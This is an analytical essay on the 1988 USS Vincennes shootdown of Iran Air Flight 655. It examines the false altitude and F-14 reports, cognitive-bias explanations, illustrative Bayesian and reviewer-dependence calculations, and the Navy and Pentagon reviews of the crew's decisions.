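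The evidence for the third condition is good but incomplete. The tapes show that the coordinator had selected the airliner at the start of its flight, and Crist assumed that the coordinator's character readout (CRO) was still showing its altitude at the end. If so, the coordinator had the correct altitude in front of him.

The only evidence for the fourth condition is testimony. The coordinator could have misread the number, misspoken, or reported the altitude correctly and later misremembered it as a descent. The other altitudes the crew recalled show how badly memory could fail. But the force air-warfare officer also recalled continuous reports of declining altitude, and Captain Rogers recalled hearing of a descent, so an error of memory alone is less likely.

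The coordinator's testimony gives some support for the word "unconscious". He said he had used every gap on the circuit to keep the command team informed, because he feared the fight with the boats would distract them from the aircraft. Someone trying to deceive his officers would be unlikely to keep urging them to look at the track.

By this definition, scenario fulfillment describes few of the people involved. The identification supervisor probably did see 1100 on his remote control indicator (RCI), but he attached it to the wrong aircraft. Captain Rogers usually relied on better-trained operators instead of reading his CRO himself, so he heard the false altitude in a spoken report. The force air-warfare officer had the correct altitude on his console but, in Crist's account, passed on the coordinator's reports without checking it. The definition could still fit the coordinator and the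 few others who reported or supported a descent, but Department of Defense reviewers could not establish whether those others had reached their view independently.

### How it differs from related errors

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to read evidence in its favor. It can occur even when the evidence is accurate. Vincennes detected no radar emissions from the approaching aircraft, and Crist wrote that Rogers held his fire at 20 miles for this reason. Yet when Rogers later listed his grounds for firing, he included the lack of emissions, commenting that an F-14 can approach with its radar off. That comment was true, and nobody misreported the lack of emissions, but Rogers had first treated it as a reason to wait and then as something an attack could explain.

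Perceptual expectancy affects what a person sees or hears when the signal is unclear. The force air-warfare officer recalled that after Rogers ordered the crew to illuminate the aircraft with fire-control radar, it seemed to veer toward the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery. The tapes show no such turn, with the recorded course staying between about 209 and 211 degrees from 0652 until impact. The crew also assigned an illuminator to the aircraft only after Rogers had turned the firing key. The aircraft's bearing from Vincennes did change, from 018 degrees at 16 miles to 010 at 10 miles, as it does when an aircraft flying straight will pass to one side. An officer waiting for a fighter to react could have mistaken that change for a turn.

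The altitude error is harder to explain this way. A symbol moving across a busy screen is open to interpretation, but a CRO showing an altitude of 11,000 feet leaves much less room for it. Scenario fulfillment is therefore a stronger claim than perceptual expectancy, because it means that expectation overrode a clear reading. If the coordinator confused the range with the altitude, the error looks more like ordinary expectancy, since he would have had two numbers to mix up and a reason to accept the wrong one.

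Task fixation means concentrating on one job and neglecting others. Rogers kept his display and his selected track on the gunboats during the last three minutes before he decided to fire. He considered the boats the more immediate danger, so this may have been a sensible choice of priorities. Whether or not this was fixation, he missed data he wasn't looking at, whereas in scenario fulfillment a person has the data and changes them.

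In groupthink, members of a group suppress doubts to preserve agreement. The closest the Vincennes crew came to this was at 0651, when an officer correctly read that the aircraft was slowly climbing through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and the force air-warfare officer that it was possibly a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and there is no record that anyone told the officer to be quiet. His warning had no effect, seemingly more because of inattention than pressure to conform.

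Later experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The identification supervisor came closest to it when he accepted the code on his RCI as belonging to the aircraft he had selected. But the crew believed one another over the computer about the aircraft's altitude. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

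### A worked example of the prior

The crew's expectation of an F-14 was not necessarily unreasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, separates what someone believed beforehand from how he handled the evidence. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds beforehand are called the prior. Here the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the aircraft is an F-14, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the aircraft is an airliner.

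The prior depends on the reference class, the group of past cases with which one compares the new one. The Department of Defense investigators' counts allow at least five choices:

- **All entries in the day's schedule.** They listed ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas on 3 July. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from the same field between 25 June and 2 July.
- **Separate takeoffs.** The ten entries have only six flight numbers and departure times, because some flights went on to several cities. Six is the better count of civil takeoffs.
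- **Morning takeoffs.** Flight 655 was the only civil departure listed before 12:40 local time. Six of the eight F-14 patrols fell between 0500 and 0900 Greenwich time, the period that includes its takeoff. That is three patrols for every four mornings, against one airliner each Sunday morning.
- **Challenges to F-14s.** Between 2 June and 2 July, US ships challenged seven F-14s, all in the later part of that period, and two airliners.
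- **Challenges to all Iranian military aircraft.** Ships challenged 125 of these in the same month, against the same two airliners.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an airliner at this stage of its flight has a 90 percent chance of showing a steady climb and an attacking F-14 has a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that any other profile would be reported to the captain as a descent. A climb then divides the odds of an F-14 by nine, and a reported descent multiplies them by nine.

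| Reference class | Military to civil | Prior probability of a military aircraft | After a correctly reported climb (invented) | After a falsely reported descent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All schedule entries | 1 to 10 | 9% | 1% | 47% |
| Separate takeoffs | 1 to 6 | 14% | 2% | 60% |
| Morning takeoffs | 3 to 4 | 43% | 8% | 87% |
| Challenges to F-14s | 7 to 2 | 78% | 28% | 97% |
| Challenges to all military aircraft | 125 to 2 | 98% | 87% | 99.8% |

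The prior ranges from 9 to 98 percent, although every row uses figures from the same investigation. The morning takeoffs seem the best match for an unidentified aircraft that had just left Bandar Abbas, though they cover only eight days of patrols. The challenge figures are a worse match because they mainly cover aircraft that already looked suspicious. More than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area each week, but only two of the 150 challenges in a month were to airliners, so crews must have cleared most airliners without a challenge. Flight 655 began as an "assumed enemy" only because of where it took off, so applying the 98 percent figure to it would treat that suspicion as evidence.

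Still, a sailor on Vincennes could have formed a high prior in good faith that the aircraft was a fighter. His own experience of the Gulf consisted largely of challenges to military aircraft, and he had heard an F-14's transponder code announced, evidence that the table leaves out. If he started at 98 percent and saw the aircraft climb, he would end at 87 percent. He would still think he was probably facing a fighter, and he would have handled the evidence correctly, though he might have chosen a poor reference class.

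Reporting the climb as a descent is another kind of fault. In the morning row, it leads the listener to put the probability of an F-14 at 87 percent when it should be 8 percent. It also misleads people who did not share the reporter's expectation, because a listener treats a spoken altitude as new evidence, independent of what he already thinks. If that altitude came from the reporter's belief in an attack, a listener who adds it to his own suspicion counts the same belief twice.

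The example simplifies in the crew's favor by treating every F-14 as an attacker. An F-14 starting a routine patrol would also climb, and the last Iranian air attack on shipping that investigators could confirm was by F-4s on 2 February. A realistic prior probability of an attack would be lower than the prior probability that the aircraft was an F-14.

The reviewers disagreed about how much altitude could prove. Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators of "no hostile intent", although he had in mind mainly aircraft above 25,000 feet. Crowe argued that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack within those nine miles. If he was right, an attacker might well have climbed. If the invented probability of an attacker climbing rises from 10 to 60 percent, a climb reduces the morning figure only from 43 to 33 percent. The guidance about attackers who behave normally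 likewise removes most of the value of any evidence that could clear an aircraft.

### The psychologists before Congress

After the Navy published its findings, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee announced that the committee would hold its own investigation. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on the findings, interpreted the Navy's likely study of combat stress as a tacit admission that things had gone wrong aboard the ship. In October 1988 the committee heard from psychologists.

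Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan gave the explanation closest to the medical team's. According to a blog post, *The psychology of USS Vincennes incident* (2014), he told Congress that Rogers and his crew had suffered from "expectancy bias" because they believed the aircraft was hostile and so failed to see an airliner climbing. Nisbett's explanation was broader than Fogarty's, since it covered the captain and the whole crew. It fits Rogers poorly, because he was not watching the altitude.

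Nisbett also told the committee that errors of this sort "can be anticipated" and that procedures could make them rarer or less serious (Los Angeles Times, 1988). If he was right, the Navy could not treat the coordinator's mistake as unforeseeable.

Two other psychologists stressed different causes. Richard Pew cited research showing that people make more errors when they have to switch tasks before finishing the first, because switching strains memory. Three operators on Vincennes switched this way at 0648, when they turned from the airliner to an Iranian patrol plane to the west for several seconds and then back. An operator who had to remember an earlier altitude to know whether an aircraft was climbing would be more likely to make a mistake after such an interruption, whatever he expected to see. Robert Helmreich said the crew should have double-checked what was happening, though he did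 not mean they should "stop and reread the manual".

The three accounts are compatible, but they do not all support scenario fulfillment. Pew's explanation would apply even to a crew that did not expect an attack, but it doesn't explain why the errors made the aircraft look more dangerous. Nisbett's explains this but not why the false reports began so late. Helmreich's addresses how an error persists rather than how it starts. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, and Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, are among the writers who examined the organization as well as the individual operator.

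Supporters of the expectancy explanation can point to the frigate Sides. *The psychology of USS Vincennes incident* contrasts Sides with Vincennes. Both ships tracked the same airspace and recorded the same information, but their captains described different situations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expectation, because Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and out of the gunfight, and the aircraft was going to pass it instead of flying toward it.

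Events aboard Sides do show that the F-14 label was not enough to produce the error. The ship's tactical action officer had heard Vincennes report an F-14 over the radio. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of how far away it would pass and partly because he doubted an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, which was about right, and turned his attention to the patrol plane. If expectation distorted the altitude on Vincennes, it was probably the expectation of an attack and not simply the belief that the aircraft was an F-14.

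### Klein's objection

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how experienced people make decisions under pressure, objected to explanations of this kind. He thought the crew had built a plausible story from the cues they had, and that calling the result a "bias" explains little.

Much of the record supports him. The investigators listed 16 indicators that Rogers recalled using. Many were accurate. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, the aircraft did not answer warnings, intelligence had predicted an attack that weekend, and the flight was more than three miles from the center of its airway, where Rogers was used to seeing airliners. Three plainly contradict the tapes: the Mode II code, the falling altitude and a supposed maneuver into an attack position. With those three included, the story of an attack was coherent. Anyone in Rogers's position who received the same reports might have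 believed it, whether or not he was prone to bias.

The objection also points to a weakness in the term "expectancy bias," which tends to be applied only once an expectation has turned out to be wrong. People rely on expectations all the time, usually with good results. If an F-14 really had been diving at Vincennes, the same readiness to see an attack would have looked like skill. Because the label is usually applied in hindsight, it gives a navy little help in predicting the next error.

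The reply is that a story built from cues can explain a belief but not the source of a false cue, and no data for the airliner showed a descent before the missiles hit it. Klein's account works well for Rogers, who drew a sensible conclusion from false reports, but less well for the coordinator, who gave those reports despite having a correct readout at his console. Explaining his error without distortion requires another source for the reported descent, such as the swap of range and altitude or the friendly jet that took over the airliner's old track number.

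The dispute therefore depends on whether the coordinator had a misleading cue. If he did, Klein is largely right, and the remedy is to remove the source of confusion. If he read a rising altitude and reported a falling one, the crew's belief about what was happening had begun to distort the information they were using, and a clearer display might not have prevented the error.

A recording of the internal circuit would have largely settled this. If the coordinator had called out "eleven, ten, nine" and his listeners had taken the numbers as thousands of feet, nobody would need to suppose that he distorted an altitude. If he had said "altitude nine thousand, descending" while his console showed 12,000, that would suggest he distorted or misread the number. The full text of Enclosure 18 could also help, especially if the medical team asked him what he remembered seeing on his CRO.

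Experiments could test the general claim, though not this case. Researchers could show trained crews the same climbing aircraft, lead half of them to expect an attack, and vary whether the console displays something confusing, such as a reused track number or a range that resembles an altitude. If crews wrongly reported a descent mainly when the confusing item was present, and about equally in both groups, the results would support Klein's side. If the error appeared mainly among crews who expected an attack, even with the word "ascending" beside the aircraft's symbol, the medical team's explanation would look much stronger. The reports from Vincennes would fit best with a third result, in which crews made the error only when they both expected an attack and saw the confusing number.

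## Why the people who could have checked did not catch the errors

Other people could have caught both the tactical information coordinator's report of a descent and the F-14 label before these errors contributed to a missile launch. Two officers in the combat information center (CIC) were supposed to screen what the air-defense operators said. The captain could ask questions or wait, an admiral in Bahrain could withhold his agreement, and the crew of the frigate Sides had the same aircraft on their own radar.

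### The anti-air warfare coordinator

The anti-air warfare coordinator was the closest person who could have checked the reports, because he was nominally in charge of the operators making them. He had selected the airliner within a minute of takeoff, which put its altitude and transponder code on his character readout (CRO). He later remembered it at about 9,000 feet and 360 to 380 knots midway through the flight, which matches the tapes. But he remembered it at 6,000 to 7,000 feet at the moment of engagement, when it was at nearly 13,000.

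The tapes also suggest that the coordinator was distracted by difficulty using his console. From 0652 he was trying to authorize a missile engagement, which the system required before it would assign a fire-control radar. The missile system supervisor pressed the button to request that authorization more than 20 times before the captain turned the firing key. The console was prompting the coordinator to select a weapon, but he pressed the wrong button five times. He pressed the right one, "Standard missile", three seconds after the captain had turned the key. The Department of Defense investigators list these button presses without connecting them to the altitude error, but an officer looking for a button is unlikely to have been comparing altitudes as well.

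Captain Rogers had certified this officer for the post even though the officer had not completed the formal qualification. General Crist wrote that the officer had learned the job only by doing it. Fogarty's team judged the air-defense watch experienced and qualified, except in this officer's position.

According to Fogarty, who drew on the medical team's advice, the tactical information coordinator also saw that his superior, the anti-air warfare coordinator, was an inexperienced and weak leader, and took on a leading role himself. He was an enlisted man, but on 3 July everyone accepted his reports. The ship's communications plan made this easier. The investigators list the captain and the tactical information coordinator among the stations entitled to use the main internal voice circuit, but not the anti-air warfare coordinator. The tactical information coordinator could therefore speak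 directly to the captain's end of the room without going through his superior.

The evidence that the coordinator's leadership was "weak" is hard to assess without the medical team's full statement, but the tapes record his trouble with the console, which fits that description.

### The force air-warfare officer and the altered watch

A more experienced officer would normally have held the coordinator's post. Rogers had inherited a written battle organization from 1985, which the Pacific Fleet also used as a model for its other Aegis cruisers. He changed it on the way to the Gulf in May 1988 because Vincennes was going to act as air-warfare commander for the whole task force. One of two senior officers, the combat systems officer or the operations officer, would sit beside him as force air-warfare officer, under the call sign "GW". The tactical action officer, seated nearby, would run the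 surface fight.

The change put the captain's best air-defense officer beside him. The man on duty on 3 July had served aboard for five years and was fully qualified as an anti-air warfare coordinator. The crew had practiced the arrangement off the Philippines and in the Gulf of Oman. Crist called it a sound tactical decision and thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen the harm it did.

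The experienced officer's new seat was away from the air-defense consoles, and his inexperienced replacement could not screen the operators' reports before they went further. Crist wrote that this "in effect denied a double check" on information from that part of the room. Fogarty's team found that the anti-air warfare coordinator had become largely a console operator.

The officer who now had to do the screening was also responsible for the air defense of the force and of the ship. He spoke for the ship on the command radio net to Rear Admiral Less, reporting the surface and air situation for Vincennes, Sides and the frigate Elmer Montgomery. At 0650 and 0651, while the crew dealt with a jammed gun, he was reporting an inbound F-14 to Less and asking him to agree to an engagement. Fogarty concluded that these combined duties had reduced the officer's ability to judge the aircraft's identity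 and flight path for himself.

He had the means to check whether the aircraft was descending. Crist wrote that a quick look at the CRO in front of him would have shown the altitude increasing, but this slightly oversimplifies the check. Nobody could recover data from his console, so it is unknown whether he still had the airliner selected. The altitude was also rising by only about 30 feet a second, so he would have had to watch it for several seconds or remember an earlier figure.

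He could have caught the error by comparing a new altitude reading with one he remembered. He testified that he never saw an altitude above 11,000 feet, and the airliner passed that height about 50 seconds before Rogers turned the key. If his memory was right, he did not check the altitude again in that time. A reading of 12,000 feet would have contradicted any report that the aircraft was descending from 11,000 feet.

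The officer explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these operators and knew them to be reliable. The altitudes they reported had been correct for most of the flight. Crist was unsympathetic, pointing out that the reports had turned into shouting by the end, which should have prompted the officer to look for himself. He also noted that the officer had passed on the word of one or two junior petty officers to the captain as fact.

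In his endorsement, Admiral Crowe defended the senior officers in general, arguing that nobody in a battle can double-check every piece of data. He also wrote that the force air-warfare officer or the anti-air warfare coordinator should "confirm or disaffirm" important reports, especially ones that change the picture just as the captain is about to fire. The two positions are compatible because few reports are of that kind, though the report of a sudden descent inside 15 miles was one of them.

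### The call of "possible" commercial aircraft

One officer did look at the altitude and draw the right conclusion. At 0651 he jumped up to report "possible COMAIR", the Navy's shorthand for commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in reply.

The published report blacks out the officer's name. He may have been the CIC officer, because the investigators cite adjacent pages of testimony for this call and for the CIC officer's position. The CIC officer had no console. Rogers had placed him at a table behind the force air-warfare officer to keep a log, and from there he could see the large screens and the force air-warfare officer's CRO. If he made the call, he had probably read the climb from that CRO, which the force air-warfare officer failed to consult two minutes later.

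The warning came almost three minutes before Rogers fired. Nobody disputed it, but nobody had the job of resolving its conflict with the F-14 report. The Department of Defense chronology does not record anyone asking the officer for his reasons or checking the timetable again. It also does not record anyone telling Less, who agreed in that same minute to engage an F-14, that there was any doubt. The F-14 report had also begun as a "possible", but the qualifier was dropped before the report reached the other ships, while the commercial aircraft remained one man's suggestion. Crowe recommended that ships operating near airliners adopt a formal procedure for designating targets. Such a procedure could have required someone to respond to the warning rather than only acknowledge it.

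### The captain

Rogers had very little time. Fogarty estimated that about 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between Rogers first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and Crist thought the real decision had to be made in less than one minute. Iran's Maverick missiles could be launched from up to 13 miles away, and the ship's own missiles became less effective at ranges under 10 miles. At its recorded speed, the aircraft crossed the distance between those two limits in about half a minute, and the false reports that it was descending reached Rogers around that time.

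The captain was running a gun battle for most of the period. A round stuck in the forward gun at 0650, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the after gun to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment across the combat information center. At about the same time, he was given command of Sides in addition to Montgomery. His large-screen display labeled the aircraft an F-14 but did not show its altitude. He also commanded "by negation", a naval practice in which subordinates carry on unless the commander objects, so a report could affect what happened next without his active agreement.

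Captain Rogers could have fired at 20 miles but chose to wait because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. He waited more than a minute. Someone could have saved the airliner by checking the identification in that time, but the next important news he received was a false report that the aircraft was descending. If Cox is right that Rogers asked for an update using the old track number, he did attempt a check, but the answer described a different aircraft.

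Rogers recalled using the 16 indicators below. "Uninformative" means the indicator was accurate, or nearly so, but did little to distinguish an attacker from an airliner.

| What Rogers cited | Verdict | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas | True | At least one arrived on 25 June |
| Iranian fighters flew during the sea battle of 18 April | True | Eleven F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas that day |
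| Warnings of a threat over the 4 July weekend | True | They did not concern any particular aircraft |
| Hostile activity predicted after an Iraqi victory | True | One warning specified ship attacks by the Revolutionary Guard, whose boats Vincennes was already fighting |
| No answer to radio warnings | Uninformative | An airliner's crew talking on other frequencies would also be silent |
| Not on the airway's centerline | Uninformative | It was 3.35 miles off, in an airway extending 10 miles to each side |
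| Lower than airliners usually flew | Uninformative | It had just taken off and was cleared only to 14,000 feet |
| Increasing speed | Uninformative | It rose from 360 to 385 knots; an Airbus normally climbs at 350–370 and cruises at 450–460 |
| Decreasing altitude | False | It climbed until the missiles hit |
| Constant bearing, decreasing range (a collision course) | True early, false later | The bearing was 025 degrees at 34 miles, 018 at 16 and 010 at 10 |
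| Mode II-1100 | False | The aircraft sent only Mode III-6760 |
| No radar emissions, though an F-14 can fly with its radar off | Uninformative | The ships were unlikely to detect the airliner's weather radar either |
| F-14s could attack ships with missiles | Unproven | Cox writes that analysts thought it possible but had no intelligence that Iran had done the conversion |
| Maneuvering into an attack position | False | The recorded course stayed almost constant |
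| Ship's missiles less effective inside 10 miles | Uninformative | A reason to decide quickly, whatever the aircraft was |
| No means of identifying it by sight | Uninformative | This was equally true of an airliner |

The four true indicators gave Rogers good reason to expect trouble from Bandar Abbas, but none was about this aircraft. Most of the accurate points about the aircraft itself fit an airliner at least as well as a fighter. The case that it was an attacking F-14 therefore depended heavily on the three indicators marked false. Rogers could not have sorted his list this way in the time he had. His advisers could have told him that the aircraft was climbing steadily and that its transponder was replying only in Mode III, two facts missing from his list.

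Crowe argued that Captain Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft the same way without the F-14 label. That is a serious argument about whether Rogers was entitled to fire, but it gives less reason to think he would have fired, since he had already held back once when a single expected sign of an F-14 was missing.

### The task force commander

According to the investigators, Rear Admiral Less agreed to the engagement because Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14 and reported it inbound, and because he had told the ship to warn it first. The identification and the inbound report both came from the ship whose judgment he was reviewing. The warning was a useful precaution, but it could check the identification only if the pilot heard it and replied.

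Less had no radar picture to compare with the report. His staff had the airline schedules in the operations office, but nobody had plotted them in the room where he was following the fight. Someone who fetched them might have noticed that only one civil flight fit a takeoff at that hour. But the staff had about three minutes to do this and no particular reason to try, because Vincennes had not reported that an officer thought the aircraft might be commercial.

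He had also relied on Vincennes for information about the gunboats. At 0639 he asked the ship to verify that the boats were not leaving, and Vincennes answered that they were closing. He then allowed the ship to open fire. According to Cox, he did not know that Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters.

Fogarty found that Less agreed partly because he trusted Rogers and the Aegis system. But Aegis had never recorded a Mode II reply from the aircraft. Less heard a voice report of what operators believed, and his trust in Aegis seems to have made the report more credible to him, even though the system's data differed from it. Rogers did not strictly need Less's agreement, since the rules of engagement let a commander on the scene act in self-defense when there was no time to consult. Less's approval added no information to the original identification of the aircraft as an F-14, though an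 outsider might count it as a second identification.

### USS Sides

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, heading west through the Strait of Hormuz under Commander David Carlson, who later publicly criticized Vincennes's conduct. Sides's radar picked up the airliner at about 0648, 32 miles away at 1,500 feet. Its tactical action officer ordered a fire-control radar onto the airliner, and Sides sent a "weapons on target" message over the data link.

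Several men then watched the aircraft climb. One saw it pass 5,000 feet and another followed it to 9,000 or 10,000. An operator who challenged it by radio read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode III code beginning with 67, and decided it was a "HAJ" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular Iran Air service. A shipmate remembered agreeing with him and said they had both told the tactical action officer, who did not recall this. Another man remembered growing excitement and yelling in the ship's CIC about a commercial aircraft.

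Carlson's own conclusion is less clear. The Department of Defense chronology says he judged the aircraft no threat because of its passing distance, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and "precedent." Since he considered what an F-14 could do, he may not have ruled out that the aircraft was one. Cox goes further and says that Carlson took it for a civilian airliner after it ignored radio calls and a fire-control radar while climbing steadily.

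Cox also writes that Carlson kept this assessment to himself because he assumed that Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, had a better picture than his own. Cox does not cite an interview, and the investigators' published chronology gives no reason for Carlson's silence. The explanation is believable, though, because Vincennes had the more powerful radar and was the air-warfare commander for the force, and Carlson had just come under Rogers's tactical command.

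If the chronology is right, Carlson may also have had less to report than later accounts suggest. His operators had identified a specific airliner, but their conclusion may have reached only the tactical action officer. Carlson had reason not to worry about his own ship because of how far from Sides the aircraft would pass, but that distance had no bearing on whether Vincennes was safe. The aircraft's climb, civil code and lack of emissions would have been useful to both ships.

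Vincennes did receive some of the information Sides had. The two ships exchanged the radar track over the data link, and Sides broadcast its own warning to the aircraft at 0653. The sailor handling the international distress frequency aboard Vincennes remembered hearing another ship warn an aircraft just as he was about to speak. But the warning did not include Sides's assessment that the aircraft was harmless, and the earlier "weapons on target" message could even have suggested the opposite to anyone who noticed it.

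Sides could have used the command net on which Vincennes had reported the F-14, since he and Less were both listening to it. A short call that the aircraft was climbing and looked like the regular Iran Air flight would have given Admiral Less his only independent information. Aboard Vincennes, the call would have gone to the force air-warfare officer, who was already overloaded and convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, so it might not have changed the outcome.

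The two crews saw broadly similar data. Radar on both ships showed the aircraft climbing, and both ships received the civil code, although the chronology mentions no Mode II reading aboard Sides. The ships' positions relative to the airliner differed more. From the recorded bearings and courses, it would have passed roughly 3 miles from Vincennes and 15 from Sides. Sides was also out of the gunfight, so its crew had less reason to expect an aircraft to join an attack on them. Each captain faced an aircraft that did not answer the radio and emitted no detectable radar signals. Carlson found the lack of emissions reassuring, while Rogers eventually accepted that an F-14 could also have no detectable emissions.

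### Why so many people added so little checking

By the time Rogers fired, the identification supervisor, the tactical information coordinator, the force air-warfare officer and Less had all accepted that the aircraft was an F-14. They had not each reached that conclusion independently, so their agreement was not strong evidence that it was correct.

Suppose that a reviewer misses 10 percent of errors. If four reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss the same error is

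0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If one of them examines the evidence and the other three copy his answer, all four miss whatever he misses, which is still 1 error in 10. The extra three have cost time and added confidence without catching anything.

Real reviewers usually fall between these cases, but even a little dependence greatly increases the share of errors they all miss. Suppose each reviewer still misses 10 percent of errors, but one percentage point of that comes from a bad source they all share, and the rest from separate lapses. Together the four now miss about 1 error in 100, a hundred times as many as if they were fully independent. Adding more reviewers scarcely helps, because all of them will be wrong whenever the source is wrong.

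The same arithmetic affects how much a listener should believe. Suppose each observer is nine times as likely to say "F-14" when the aircraft is an F-14 as when it is an airliner. If four observers independently say "F-14," the odds that it is one rise by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561. If one observer says it and three people repeat him, the odds rise only by a factor of 9. A captain who started at even odds should be 99.98 percent sure in the first case and 90 percent sure in the second, but in a noisy room he would hear four voices in both cases.

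The numbers are invented, and no one can calculate the degree of dependence aboard Vincennes, but the testimony shows that it was high. The F-14 label came mainly from one transponder reading, perhaps reinforced by a rumor about the signals intelligence room. The three crew members who backed the report of a descent may not have reached that view independently. The radar console supervisor remembered hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet, but said his own console did not display altitude.

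Agreement from outside the ship could also lack independent evidence. At 0651 the tactical information coordinator told the aircraft carrier Forrestal, in the Gulf of Oman, that the track was an F-14, and the carrier replied that it held the track. Its radar plane never detected the airliner, so the carrier was probably seeing a copy of the track sent over the data link. Montgomery, about five miles from Vincennes, never had the airliner on radar either. Among the US units whose contacts the investigators describe, only Vincennes and Sides had their own readings of the airliner.

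The checks that used those readings mostly worked. The tactical information coordinator's second query returned a civil code, an officer aboard Vincennes noticed the climb, and operators on Sides recognized the Iran Air flight. The people with authority over the missiles relied on what others told them. Crowe's proposed rule, that a senior officer confirm any late and important change, would have made one of them check the data directly. But that officer would have needed time to read the altitude, and Rogers's watch arrangement gave the task to a man with radio duties and a man who could not work his console.

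## What the official reviews concluded and what their critics answered

### The Pentagon's first account

Admiral Crowe briefed the press on the day of the shootdown, and most of what he told reporters about the aircraft was wrong. Frank Carlucci, then the secretary of defense, recalled in an interview published by ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, that Crowe had phoned him in the middle of the night to say the Navy had shot down an Iranian F-14. A couple of hours later, Crowe called back to say that nobody was sure it was an F-14. Carlucci added that Crowe had volunteered to give the briefing, although both men knew that initial reports are never accurate.

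The Pentagon released the investigation on 19 August. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's statements with Fogarty's findings on four points. The table below adds the ship's report from the afternoon of 3 July and uses the tape data for the moment of launch.

| Point | Crowe to the press | The ship's report | The investigation |
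|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 445 knots (512 mph) | 385 knots (443 mph) |
| Altitude | 7,000–9,000 feet, diving | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | On a course straight at the ship | Inside the corridor, just over 3 miles from the centerline |
| Transponder | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | Mode II-1100 | Mode III-6760 only |

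According to Time, Crowe presented his figures for the plane's speed and altitude as Aegis tracking data. But they match the ship's report so closely that they probably came from the crew. If so, the public heard the crew's mistaken memories described as radar data.

This version remained the official one for almost seven weeks, though leaks in August contradicted it. During that time President Reagan endorsed the shootdown as a justifiable defensive action. Carlucci still repeated part of this version in ADST interviews that began in 1997. He said that the airliner had not been sending a civil code, although in 1988 he had approved a report establishing that it was.

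### Fogarty, Crist and Crowe

Fogarty finished his report on 28 July and sent it up the chain of command. Crist endorsed it with changes on 5 August, as did Crowe on 18 August, and Carlucci approved the result the next day. All four cleared Captain Rogers, but they disagreed about how much the crew's errors had mattered and whether anyone should be held accountable for them.

In the Department of Defense report, Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy. He thought Rogers had followed the rules of engagement and acted prudently on the information he had. He also thought Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a nearby battle.

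Fogarty also judged that Aegis had performed excellently, and thought Rogers might not have fired if its data had been his only source of tactical information. But Rogers could hardly have relied on that data alone, because he would have had to ignore the F-14 tag on the large screen, read a small numerical display during a gunfight and disregard what his crew was telling him.

General Crist agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts available to him. He was much harder on the force air-warfare officer, who had told Rogers that the aircraft was descending rapidly without looking at his own readout. Crist wrote that this last report "may have been pivotal".

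Crowe thought the altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive. He cited the little time left, the many other uncertainties, and Rogers's statement that the altitude was one piece of information among many. Carlucci went further at the news conference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, he said that no single error had been crucial and that even together the errors did not decisively change the picture.

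If Crist was right, a correct altitude might have saved the airliner, so the officer's false report mattered. Crowe's view implies that Rogers would have fired even if he had known the aircraft was climbing, in which case the crew's mistakes would explain very little. The deaths would follow from the ship's orders, the place where it was fighting and the amount of doubt its captain was expected to tolerate. Crowe meant to defend the crew, but his argument is also a severe criticism of those arrangements.

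The evidence somewhat favors Crist, because Rogers had already held fire once when a sign of a fighter was missing. No one can know whether he would have waited again at 10 miles.

### The censure

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist rejected this and issued the force air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his reports to his captain were accurate. The *Los Angeles Times* attributed the proposed letter to Fogarty's panel, but the Department of Defense documents show it was Crist's.

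Crowe asked Carlucci to withdraw the censure because he did not think the officer's performance amounted to culpability. He also argued that a non-punitive letter is a private lesson that stays out of an officer's file and should not affect his career, and that so much publicity had made this impossible. Carlucci withdrew the censure, which surprised many naval officers, according to the Los Angeles Times.

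Crowe's second reason is a fair objection to that particular letter, but it does not show that the officer had done his job, and Crowe's own advice on confirming late reports suggests that he had not.

Nobody aboard Vincennes received formal punishment. Rogers kept his command until May 1989 and then led a Navy group that trained officers for combat. In 1990 he received the Legion of Merit for his time in command, and the citation did not mention the airliner. He retired in 1991 after the Navy passed him over for promotion to admiral.

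### The argument that the shootdown was reasonable

Crowe set out the fullest defense of Rogers. He wrote of six significant problems that the captain could neither control nor discount, but listed seven items. The seventh is a rule about who bears the burden of proof, and much of the argument depends on it.

**The ship was already in a fight.** Crowe held that Iran had started the fight and was therefore the proximate cause of the airliner's loss. The Department of Defense chronology partly supports this. At 0615 the crew of the ship's helicopter reported fire from a group of small boats, describing flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Vincennes headed north at high speed. The boats were seven or eight miles off when sighted at 0618 and later closed to about four. Rogers said he had been ready to break off until they turned toward him.

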